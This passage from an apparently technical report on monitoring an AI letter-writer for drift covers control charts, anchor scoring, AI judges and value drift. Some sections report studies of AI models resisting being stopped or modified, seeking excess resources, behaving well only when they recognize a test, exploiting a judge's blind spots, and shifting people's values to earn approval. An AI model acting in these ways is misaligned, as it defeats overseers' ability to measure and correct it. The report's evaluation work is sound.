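The record of each reset should give the date, the reason and the size of the change the office expects. Reviewers can estimate how much the legal notice lowers scores by scoring some letters with it and some without it. If the notice lowers scores by 0.3 points but the average falls by 0.5, the office should lower its target by only 0.3 and investigate the remaining 0.2. Recalculating the target from the new scores would hide that remainder. Xie adds that when a system's behavior changes, guarantees based on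 its old behavior may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

### Two charts and a limit on total movement

An office can also run a fixed and a rolling chart on the same scores. Helm and colleagues advise against relying on a single chart. Suppose the letters have improved to 7.5 and then drop overnight to 6.8, before anyone has updated the fixed target of 7. A fixed three-sigma chart has only a 2 percent chance of signalling in the first week, while one with a four-week rolling baseline has a slightly better than even chance. Only the fixed chart is useful for detecting a slow decline. If it signals and the rolling chart does not, the likely causes are slow drift or an old change that nobody recorded.

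Running both charts produces more false alarms, and the fixed chart still needs an occasional reset. Five resets that each lower the target by 0.2 points would lower it by a full point, even if each had a sensible reason. Comparing each version of the AI only with the one before it creates the same problem. To guard against this, the office can limit the total drop from the original target and require a direct comparison with the original letters before anyone exceeds that limit.

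A limit of this kind also makes a rolling baseline much safer. Suppose the baseline is the mean of the last four weeks but may never go below 6.8. During the office's decline, it reaches 6.8 in about week 13 and then works as a fixed baseline. Without noise, the CUSUM signals in week 25, when the letters have lost 0.5 points: the 0.2 that the limit allows plus the 0.3 lost before a fixed chart signals. The office can choose the limit by deciding how much extra loss to risk.

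Raising the baseline should also require a recorded decision and more than a few good weeks. If the baseline rose automatically but never fell, a run of good luck would raise it permanently. Even if the letters never changed, the best four-week average in a year would typically be about 0.2 points above the true level. With a target that high, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about every ten weeks.

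## Separating reviewer drift from output drift with anchors

All of these charts assume that the reviewers' leniency, L(t), stays at zero, but the evidence about how people judge AI makes that doubtful. The benefits office can measure L(t) by having its reviewers score letters that have not changed.

### The anchor estimate

Suppose the office saves some letters from its setup period as anchors and mixes a few of them into the reviewers' work every week. In week *t*, new letters score Q(t) + L(t) on average, plus noise. The anchors score A + L(t), plus noise, where A is their true quality, which stays the same. Subtracting the anchors' average from the new letters' average removes L(t) and leaves Q(t) − A. The office doesn't know A, but A cancels when it subtracts the same difference from the start of the year:

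change in quality = (new letters − anchors, now) − (new letters − anchors, at the start).

The change in the anchors' average is the estimate of reviewer drift. The next table applies this estimate to the earlier model's adapting reviewers, whose reference point moves 40 percent of the way toward current output each week.

| Average score | Start | After 52 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New letters | 7.00 | 6.95 | −0.05 |
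| Anchors | 7.00 | 7.99 | +0.99 |
| New letters minus anchors | 0.00 | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The new letters seem almost as good as ever, but reviewers now give nearly 8 to letters that used to get 7. The true decline in the model's letters is therefore 1.04 points.

The estimate is correct only if reviewers are as lenient toward the anchors as toward new letters. This condition fails if they can tell which letters are anchors, or if their standard moves more for some letters than for others. In the blue-dot experiments, the shift appeared in dots of middling color, so anchors that were all excellent or terrible could miss much of the drift. The anchors should cover about the same range of quality as the reviewers' ordinary work, including borderline cases.

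Anchors may also reduce reviewer drift. In the model, if a fifth of what reviewers read is old letters of quality 7, their reference point falls less, and the average score of new letters drops by about 0.25 points over the year instead of 0.05. The anchors' scores also rise less, so the estimate is still −1.04.

### How many anchor scores the office needs

When the researchers at Duke scored the same idea twice, the change in one person's score had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. That corresponds to an error of about 1.6 points in each score (2.2/√2). If the office's reviewers are equally inconsistent, the average of *n* anchor scores has a standard error of 1.6/√n.

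| Anchor scores | Time needed at 20 a week | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | 0.36 points |
| 80 | 4 weeks | 0.18 points |
| 240 | 12 weeks | 0.10 points |
| 1,040 | 52 weeks | 0.05 points |

One week of anchors is too few to detect a drift of 0.02 points a week, so the office has to pool anchors from many weeks. Suppose reviewers score 80 new letters and 20 anchors every week, and the office compares the first 12 weeks of the year with the last 12. The estimated change in quality combines four averages and has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The letters lose 0.8 points over the 40 weeks between the midpoints of the two periods. The office would almost certainly detect a loss that large, but would usually miss a loss of 0.2 points.

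These figures assume that reviewers score the same anchors in both periods, so differences between letters cancel out. If the office drew different letters from its old stock each time, the error per score would be the full 2 points.

Pooling also makes the correction lag behind the reviewers' current standard. An average over the last 12 weeks describes their standard of about five and a half weeks ago. If they are softening by 0.02 points a week, the correction is too small by 0.11 points, which is about the size of the remaining noise. Pooling over a much longer period would increase this error by more than it reduced the noise.

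Anchors take up reading time that could go to new letters. With 80 new letters and 20 anchors, the weekly difference between their average scores has a standard error of 0.42 points, compared with 0.20 for the plain average of 100 new letters. This assumes the office already knows how each anchor normally scores. The best split for measuring the difference is about 56 new letters to 44 anchors, but it lowers the error only to 0.36. Without noise, a CUSUM of the difference with the 80–20 split would signal the office's decline in week 25. A CUSUM of the plain average would signal in week 15 if the reviewers' standard stayed fixed, but would never signal if they adapted as in the model.

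### Rescoring old exam papers

Testing organizations have dealt with this problem for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what American students know over time, and many of its questions require written answers that people score. Current scorers also score a pool of answers from a previous assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. NAEP calls this trend scoring. Separately, a second scorer checks 5 percent of current answers in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones.

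The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency responsible for NAEP, publishes the test that supervisors run on rescored answers. According to NCES's *t statistics*, they calculate

t = mean difference between new and old scores / (standard deviation of the differences / √n).

If *t* is outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scorers stop work until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, usually a discussion of sample answers or some retraining. With many answers, about 15 percent of comparisons fail this test by chance, but a false alarm leads only to a conversation. If the benefits office had 240 anchors with one old and one new score each, it would stop scoring at an average shift of about 0.22 points.

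When reviewers' standards shift, an office can retrain them toward the old standard or use the anchor estimate to correct their scores. It can also do both, as long as it keeps scoring anchors afterward, because retraining can overshoot.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of old papers can create false signs of drift or hide real drift. Test programs often pick equal numbers of papers at each score so that rare scores are well represented. But a very low score is partly bad luck, and the same paper will probably score higher when it is rescored. In the benefits office, a re-rating error of 1.6 points would mean that only 36 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between letters. If the office chose equal numbers of letters with scores from 2 to 10, their average would rise from 6 to about 6.64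 on rescoring even if no reviewer had changed. If it chose only letters that had scored 10, their average would fall to about 8.1, and the reviewers would seem to have become much stricter.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend grouping papers by their original score and, within each group, comparing the new scores with second scores that other scorers gave the same kind of papers at the time of the original scoring. In their simulations, this kept false alarms rare however the papers were chosen, while the usual test did so only when the papers matched the original distribution of scores. The office could use a simpler version by scoring each anchor again right after choosing it and using only that second score as the baseline.

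Trend scoring is one of several checks that McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes at the testing company ETS. They catch different errors.

| Check | A reviewer's score is compared with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Double scoring | Another current reviewer's score | Mistakes or drift that both reviewers share |
| Seeded answers | A score that experts agreed on | Drift on borderline answers, because the seeded ones are clear examples |
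| Trend scoring | The score the same answer got in the past | Mistakes that past reviewers made too |

### Examiners and check standards

Medical schools often test students at a series of stations, with an examiner scoring each student who comes through. Studies disagree on whether examiners drift over a day of testing. Scores rose by 0.88 percent per station in one study and fell by 0.14 percent in another, while a third found no general trend. None of the studies could distinguish a change in the examiners from a change in the students.

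*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes an exam for 113 students at Keele University in which some examiners also scored videos of student performances between live candidates. Some saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points early and 18.6 late, while the exam's scores as a whole showed no drift. Examiners had become stricter, but only the scores for the unchanged performances revealed it. The size of the effect may not carry over to office reviewers, because the examiners presumably knew that a video was not a live student, and the shift took hours rather than months. The study does show that position matters. If the benefits office always put its anchors at the start of the day, it could mistake afternoon fatigue for a decline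 in the letters, so anchors should appear at random places in the queue.

Drift can also be small when an organization controls scoring closely. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes an analysis of three annual rounds of a test used in several US states. The direction of the drift varied with the trait scored, and the net effect on students' results was less than one point on the reporting scale. According to McClellan, ETS scorers have to requalify on sample answers at the start of every shift. The office's reviewers have no such routine, so their standard may well move more.

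Laboratories use the same idea for instruments. They repeatedly measure an object called a *check standard* and plot the results on a control chart. *How are bias and variability controlled?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three possible causes of a lasting shift in the measurements: a change in the reference standards, damage to the check standard, or a change in procedure. In the office, these correspond to the reviewers' idea of good work, the anchors, and the way reviewers receive and score letters. A shift in the anchor scores is therefore a reason to investigate, since reviewer drift is the most likely explanation but not the only one. NIST also requires a check standard to be of the same type as the laboratory's ordinary work, and suggests that the laboratory can draw one at random from that work.

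### Two reviewers of an interviewing agent

An office without anchors can still learn something from reviewers who overlap. The best example so far is Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer. Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, and scored nine aspects of each, such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The index was the average of the nine scores. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch, working alone until May 21, when reviewer B took over about half of each batch.

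Within a batch, both reviewers judged the same agent, so the gap between their averages measures their difference in severity, provided that neither got harder interviews. B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. Since A worked on every batch, Zhang and Esposito could express all the scores on A's scale and follow the agent over time. From early May to August 10, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw score rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 (standard error 0.07) while the raw trend was flat.

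The index varied far more with the reviewer than with the date. An interview's batch explained 1.4 percent of the variation, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent.

Severity also differed across the rubric. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation, and the two largely agreed on whether the video froze. They disagreed most where the rubric required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Yet B was 2.2 percentage points less likely than A to flag a critical failure within the same batches. A single correction of 0.79 would have been badly wrong for some items. In the benefits office, reviewers might agree about missing appeal deadlines while one of them is much stricter about tone, so the office should calculate both severity and anchor drift for each criterion.

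Reviewers should also give an overall score. On an unreleased test version of the agent, the reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in a few weeks, but the nine-part index hardly moved. The reviewer had noticed something the rubric didn't cover.

Overlap between reviewers can reveal that their standards are drifting apart. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, which is more than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. Overlap can't reveal drift that both reviewers share. If both had become more lenient by half a standard deviation over the summer, the gap would have stayed the same and the agent would have seemed to improve by that amount. Before May 21, there was no second reviewer to compare with A. The assumption that both standards held is plausible with a fixed rubric and stable staff, but the scores can't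 test it.

The reviewers worked from recordings, so the firm could have tested for reviewer drift by mixing some March interviews into the August batches and checking whether they scored higher than before. The study's best substitute is support tickets, which don't involve the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This supports the conclusion that the agent improved, but not the figure of 0.53, because the firm was also recruiting different kinds of candidates, who may have been more or less inclined to complain.

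### How often to review

A review describes the system on the day of the review, and its value fades as the system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast this happened. Apart from changes that the firm had logged, the agent's index moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, in no predictable direction. The variance of such movement, *q*, adds up week by week. If P is the uncertainty left after the last review and D is the smallest change that matters, the review goes stale after

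s = (D² − P)/q weeks.

Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20, the effect of the firm's largest update. With P at about 0.003, this gives (0.040 − 0.003)/0.0074, or five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks. It also treats the movement as continuous, although most of it came in one jump in late May that no logged change explains.

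The best time between reviews depends on costs as well. Suppose one batch of reviews costs *c* and the office reviews every *h* weeks, so that it spends c/h a week. Between reviews, the uncertainty about quality grows from zero to qh and averages qh/2. If each unit of uncertainty costs κ a week in bad decisions, the total weekly cost is c/h + κqh/2, which is lowest at

h = √(2c/(κq)).

Suppose a batch of 100 letters costs the benefits office $500, quality typically moves by 0.1 points a week (so q is 0.01), and κ is $4,000. The office should review every √(1,000/40) = 5 weeks. It should review twice as often if mistakes were four times as costly, and half as often if a batch cost four times as much.

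The short formula ignores the noise in each batch. Zhang and Esposito also give a full version that includes it, which shortens the office's interval to about 4.4 weeks. They did not calculate an interval for the interviewing firm because they didn't know what a batch or a mistake cost it. They also prove that reviews are worth nothing if nobody can act on the results.

The formula suits a system that wanders up and down. A steady decline builds up faster over long periods than random movement does, so an office worried about one should review more often than the interval the formula gives. The formula also gives a rough interval for rescoring anchors if *q* describes how fast the reviewers' standard moves and *c* is the cost of a set of anchor scores.

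### AI judges

Zhang and Esposito write that "a judge version is a rater." An office that updates its AI judge has in effect replaced a reviewer, and the new one may be much stricter or more lenient.

Different models can give very different scores under the same rubric. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models use one rubric to rate how much generative AI could help with 1,100 combinations of tasks and occupations. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. Switching to another version from the same vendor changed the ratings as much as switching vendors, while rerunning the same model with a different random seed left the ranking almost unchanged. The study covered ratings of jobs, not letters, but there is no obvious reason to expect models that grade letters to agree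 more closely.

Before retiring an old judge, the office should have both versions score the same few hundred letters. If the new version scores 0.4 points lower throughout, adding 0.4 to its scores makes the two records comparable. But the models in Henseke and colleagues' study also ranked jobs differently, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, and adding a constant can't correct differences in ranking. The office should therefore check whether the gap is the same for good and bad letters and for each criterion. If it isn't, starting a new series is safer than adjusting the scores. Donoghue and Sgammato note that their warning about choosing old papers also applies when a revised scoring program replaces an earlier one. If the vendor withdraws the old judge without notice, the office can still have the new one score saved letters that the old judge already scored.

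AI judges are well suited to anchors. A judge that scores each letter in a new session has no access to last week's scores, and it can cheaply rescore hundreds of saved letters every week. A sudden change in those scores would reveal an unannounced update, like the one that apparently altered the GPT-4o judge between May and June 2026.

The office could avoid updates by running an open-weight judge on its own computers with a fixed prompt. Such a judge doesn't drift, but it keeps missing the same kinds of errors. If it doesn't check appeal deadlines against the case file, it will keep approving wrong deadlines while its steady scores look reassuring. The risk grows if the office tunes its letter-writing AI to score well with the judge, because tuning can then raise scores by exploiting faults the judge misses. Using several judges helps only when their mistakes differ. Henseke and colleagues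 point out that nothing in their nine sets of ratings can reveal a bias common to all nine. People should therefore keep scoring a random sample of letters, and the office should track where they disagree with the judge and whether that changes.

### How anchors go wrong

Reviewers may recognize an anchor by an old date, a former manager's signature or the style of an earlier AI, and a reviewer who suspects a test will probably read more carefully than usual. ETS tries to make its seeded answers look like ordinary ones so that they measure scorers' normal behavior. The office can update the dates and layout of its anchors, put them in the ordinary queue and occasionally ask reviewers to guess which of the letters they have just scored were old. If reviewers guess no better than chance, they aren't recognizing the anchors.

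Reviewers may also remember the score they gave an anchor last time and repeat it, which makes their standard look steadier than it is. If the adapting reviewers did this for 30 percent of the anchors, the anchors would average 7.69 at the end of the year instead of 7.99, and the office would estimate a decline of 0.74 points instead of 1.04. The remedy is a pool large enough that no reviewer has to see the same letter twice within a year. Four reviewers who split 20 anchors a week read 260 each in a year, so they need 260 saved letters.

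Anchors can become outdated even though their text stays the same. When the benefit rules change, a letter that used to be right may give the wrong deadline, and reviewers who mark it down have not become stricter. McClellan mentions test questions about whether Pluto is a planet, for which the correct answer changed. The office should record which rules each anchor depends on and retire it when those rules change. It should score replacements alongside the old anchors for a while to see how they compare. Each of these comparisons adds error, however. If the office replaced the whole set five times, with 240 scores of the old set and 240 of the new one each time, the accumulated standard error would be about a third of a point. Replacing a few letters at a time, and keeping some of the originals for as long as they remain valid, limits this error.

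Until 2019, one metal cylinder in France defined the kilogram, and over a century most of its official copies gained about 50 micrograms relative to it. NIST explains that the copies may have become heavier, the original lighter, or both. Comparing them could not show which had happened. An office whose anchors give conflicting results has a similar problem and needs an outside opinion. NIST's *SOP 17* (2019) advises laboratories that want a full check for bias to get the reference value of a check standard from an accredited outside laboratory. The office could ask experienced reviewers from another office to score its anchors, although those reviewers' standard may have moved as well.

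Finally, anchors may cover only old tasks. If every anchor is a simple award notice, the anchor scores can't show how reviewers' standards have moved on overpayment letters. The two reviewers of the interviewing agent show how much a reviewer's severity can depend on what they are judging. The Center for Assessment (2021) describes the same mistake in tests that use only multiple-choice questions to link one year with the next. Any change in how well students answer the written questions is then "equated out" and has no effect on the reported trend. The office should add anchors for each new type of letter as soon as it appears, and give each type the same weight among the anchors as it has in the mail.

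Sometimes no anchor can connect the old work with the new. When NAEP's writing test moved to computers in 2011, NCES did not report comparisons with earlier years' scores because the change had made them no longer comparable. An office that replaces its letters with phone calls would also have to start a new baseline.

For smaller changes, the office can use an unchanged model instead of unchanged letters. It keeps the original letter-writing AI and has it write a few letters each week for current cases, with the current rules in its instructions. Nobody has seen these letters before, their deadlines are up to date, and they cover new kinds of cases. The correction of Arena's votes also relied on unchanged models answering new questions. The letters are noisier than a fixed set, with an error of about 2 points each instead of 1.6, so 240 of them have a standard error of 0.13 rather than 0.10.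 The model must also stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when a vendor runs it, even under a dated name. An office that can store an open-weight model avoids that problem, and can check its copy by having it regenerate a few old letters with the original instructions and settings.

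## Drift in value judgments

When reviewers disagree about quality, the benefits office can often find out who is right, for example by checking whether a letter gives the correct appeal deadline. It can't check in the same way whether a refusal letter is respectful enough, or how strongly it should encourage a claimant to appeal. Reasonable people differ on these questions, and a reviewer who changes their mind about one may have a good reason.

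Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave language models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. In one of them, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The same model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. Across nine models, changing the language of the reasoning moved verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma moved them by 3.5. The dilemmas have no answer key, so there is no way to check which verdicts were mistakes.

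*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models differed more from the Americans' answers. An office that upgraded its model might therefore get different values along with better prose, but comparing the model with average opinion would not show whether the new values were worse.

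It is still possible to measure whether a model's values have changed without settling which values are right.

### Kaplan's test for changes in disposition

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, asks a model the same questions before and after a change. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions comes in six paraphrases, called probes, so that the result depends less on one wording. A further 35 questions ask for help with something harmful. A separate language model sorts the replies into aligned and not aligned, and hedged answers count as not aligned. Then

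drift = share of aligned replies after the change − share before it,

with each probe compared only with itself. Answers to six paraphrases of one question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the question, not the probe, as the unit when calculating margins of error.

Kaplan had every version of every model answer each probe twice to measure how much the results vary when the model stays the same. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, but in 40 comparisons on self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

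Kaplan also created drift of known strength by giving two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between runs, from 1 to 100 percent, and the rest were correct. Because any extra training can change behavior, Kaplan compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

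Finally, a finding of "no change" comes with a limit on how large a change the test could have missed. The smallest drift the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 when it did not, and 8 to 11 for Llama. More questions would lower these figures, but a better AI judge would hardly help, because the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the noise.

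### What an overall score and a single setting missed

In Kaplan's preliminary run, fully harmful training changed the overall score across seven dimensions by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Scores on two dimensions worsened much more, falling by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for acceptance of oversight, though the second figure was borderline. If the seven dimensions count equally, two falls of that size lower the average by only about 5 points, which usually wouldn't be detectable in a run with such a wide interval. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two dimensions, because chance had probably exaggerated shifts that were picked for their size. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points, which was a smaller drop but still a clear one.

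Switching off Qwen's reasoning had a more surprising effect. The table shows the change in self-interest in percentage points, and negative numbers mean fewer aligned replies.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
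| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75 percent of the training data was harmful, Kaplan found that any drift was probably within 2.9 points of zero if the model ran with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points less aligned, so the bound was correct only for the setting Kaplan had tested. Readings of Qwen's internal state also showed a change after this training, but training on correct advice shifted the readings too.

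In a separate experiment with 75 percent harmful examples, 256 tokens of reasoning (a paragraph or two) hid most of the change, reducing the drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain. The reduction was not due to Qwen reasoning in a misaligned way and then giving an aligned answer, which happened in under 2 percent of replies. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

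Kaplan deliberately used harmful data to make these small models drift, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a vendor's updates. The practical risk is still real, because companies shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. An office that tested its letter-writer only with full reasoning would not know what drift might appear with less.

### When a judge's bias cancels

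Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks. If a judge adds the same bias *b* to every score, then

(Q_after + b) − (Q_before + b) = Q_after − Q_before.

The cancellation works only if *b* stays the same, and *b* changes if a vendor updates the judge or a human reviewer's standard moves. Kaplan kept every reply so that a new judge could score the "before" and "after" replies together. The office can do the same by having reviewers score saved and current letters in one sitting, in mixed order.

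The judge's bias must also be the same for both sets of replies. A judge that overrates fluent writing will favor a more fluent new version. A judge that misses some faults will understate a change, because its errors grow with the number of faults. In Kaplan's check of medical advice, the classifier flagged 77 percent of answers known to be harmful and no correct ones. If the true share of harmful answers rose from 10 to 30 percent, such a classifier would report a rise from 7.7 to 23.1 percent, or about 15 points instead of 20. If it could not recognize one kind of harm, it would report no change however much that harm increased.

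No judge would detect drift in a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not drift less than answers to the others. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but not about a model that deliberately hides its drift. Drawing questions from real cases would make them harder to recognize as tests.

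### Changes under an unchanged model name

Some changes that look moral are changes in how a model handles the question. A yes or no answer depends on the model's view, but also on any tendency to favor the word "yes" or the option printed last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, first posted in July 2026, separates these by asking about 20 moral dilemmas in matched forms. Let p₁ be the chance that a model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsement, and p₂ the chance when "no" does. Then

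view = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull toward "yes" = p₁ − p₂.

If a model endorses an action 70 percent of the time when "yes" means endorsement and 50 percent of the time when "no" does, then on a scale from -1 to 1 its view of the action is mildly favorable (+0.2) and its bias toward answering "yes" is equally large (+0.2). Presenting the options in both orders measures the effect of position in the same way.

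A later version of the paper compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with reasoning off and the model identifier unchanged. Over those seven weeks, the effect of print order shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 in 11 matched groups of questions, while the effect of asking "do you approve?" instead of "do you oppose?" was −0.273 both times. The order effect also shrank by 41 to 48 percent in two larger comparisons. The model had also begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about animals. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model's weights do not change under one identifier, but the software that serves the model can change, and the study could not identify the cause.

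Sensitivity to print order halved. This sensitivity is not a moral view, but a change in it could still mislead an auditor. Suppose a model approves a harsh decision 40 percent of the time when "yes" is printed first and 60 percent when it is printed last. If the order effect halves, these rates become 45 and 55 percent. An auditor who always printed "yes" first would conclude that the model had become harsher, although its average approval rate is still 50 percent. To avoid this error, auditors can vary the order and wording, or let the model answer in its own words and have a judge classify the decision. In the study, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of these free-form answers.

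*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a reversal in ChatGPT-5 between August and October 2025 that is harder to attribute to the form of the question. The two tests used the same 14 opening prompts, and ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both. A difference between the two teams' procedures would probably have affected both models, so it is more likely that ChatGPT-5 itself changed. The study also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the ChatGPT app, so an office should test its AI through the same route it uses to produce its letters.

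*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles on six platforms, with a few exceptions. But according to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across successive releases of 14 models. Kaplan adds that neither Naser's study nor the ChatGPT-5 comparison gives the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether studies with different findings on drift contradict each other.

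### Which standard should count

Kaplan used only questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The office cannot avoid disputed questions, such as how a refusal should sound. If reviewers' views on such a question change, the office must choose whether to judge its AI by the old standard or the new one.

The office should judge letters against a written standard, backed by past decisions on real letters, that it fixed before the AI could influence it. Scores from two dates show a change in the letters only if reviewers applied the same standard both times. But reviewers' current standard depends partly on the letters they have been reading, just as the students rejected more ambiguous research proposals once plainly unethical ones became rare. And if the AI itself has produced the reviewers' approval, that approval is poor evidence that the AI is good. A fixed standard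 also protects claimants, who can expect the office to treat them as it treated similar people last year.

One reason to let the standard follow reviewers' and managers' considered present judgment is that the people who wrote the old standard could be wrong. Reviewers learn from complaints and from cases nobody had foreseen, and criteria drift shows that people often work out what they want only by judging examples. A second reason is that a written rule has authority only because people endorse it. Enforcing last year's rule serves nobody if reviewers and managers would now reject it after careful thought.

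Both arguments are sound as far as they go. They conflict because the second needs judgment that is "considered", while the first doubts that reviewers can tell a considered judgment from one that the AI has shaped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze this problem mathematically. They describe a person's standard at time *t* by a state θ(t), which the AI's actions can change. The same action *a* can then earn a different reward R under each state. Judging by the original standard means maximizing the first of these sums, and judging by the current one means maximizing the second:

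original standard: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₀) + R(a₂; θ₀) + ...

current standard: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + ...

In one example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them, so the first showing scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, so each later showing scores +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's approval at each step, over three or more steps, will always convert him. Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all, since clickbait is rewarded immediately.

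The original standard can fail too. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each. The table lists the five most relevant here.

| Standard used to judge the AI | Reason to use it | Weakness |
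|---|---|---|
| The person's original one | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing the person's mind | Locks in early mistakes, and can still reward some influence |
| The one held at each moment | It belongs to the person living through that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The one held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
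| The one the person would have developed without the AI | Allows ordinary changes of mind | Gives up on the AI helping the person's judgment improve |
| Every one the person could come to hold | Accepts only what all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

A letter-writing AI that learns from one letter at a time has no plan to change its reviewers, so the example of Bob overstates the danger of deliberate influence. But the office can get a similar result without intending to if it trains the next version on letters approved by reviewers who have grown used to a curt tone. There is also some direct evidence that AI can shift people's values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* describes an experiment with two models, one following moral rules and the other weighing consequences, and concludes that such models reshape human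 morality.

### A refusal letter that reviewers used to reject

Suppose the office's AI now writes refusals such as "Your claim does not meet the conditions. The decision is final unless you appeal by May 3." A year ago, reviewers sent such letters back as too cold and asked for an apology and an offer of help. Today the reviewers approve them because, they say, claimants used to read the sympathetic wording as a hint that the office might reconsider, then waited and missed the appeal deadline.

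That would be a good reason if it were true. The office can look for signs of whether reviewers have learned something or have merely got used to the tone.

| What to check | If reviewers learned something | If they got used to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Verdicts changed after a complaint, a ruling or new evidence | Verdicts changed gradually as reviewers read more curt letters |
| Scope | They accept the tone only where their reason applies | They also accept it elsewhere, such as in letters about a bereavement |
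| A month away from such letters | Approval stays about the same | Approval falls back |
| Readers who have not seen the AI's letters | Many agree once they hear the reason | Most still object |
| Effect on claimants | More of those with good grounds appeal in time | No improvement |

None of these signs is decisive alone. People can learn gradually, and they can invent a reason afterward for something they have stopped noticing. Outside readers may have adapted to the same tone in other AI writing, or may object only because they lack the reviewers' experience. Reviewers may also have stopped reading closely, which the office can check by planting an openly insulting letter.

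The effect on claimants is the best evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The office could choose the tone of each refusal at random and count missed deadlines. If 10 percent of claimants with good grounds miss the deadline after a warm letter and 7 percent after a curt one, the office would need about 1,350 such claimants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 300 letters a week that stop a payment, the trial would take at least nine weeks, and longer if only some of the claimants have good grounds.

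Even if a curt letter clearly gets more people to appeal in time, it might still treat them with less respect than they deserve. A third wording, warm but plain about the deadline, might do better on both counts. Deciding whether the remaining coldness is acceptable is a value judgment, and reviewers who have read thousands of these letters should not make it alone. Claimants or their representatives have a stronger right to be heard.

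### Reporting both scores

The office can score old and new letters by both standards without first choosing one. Here is an invented result for the tone of refusals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Letters | Last year's standard | Present standard |
|---|---|---|
| From a year ago | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| From this week | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The letters have become 1.2 points worse by last year's standard but 0.5 points better by the present one. The reviewers now prefer a different kind of letter and have not simply become more lenient, since they score the old letters lower than they did before.

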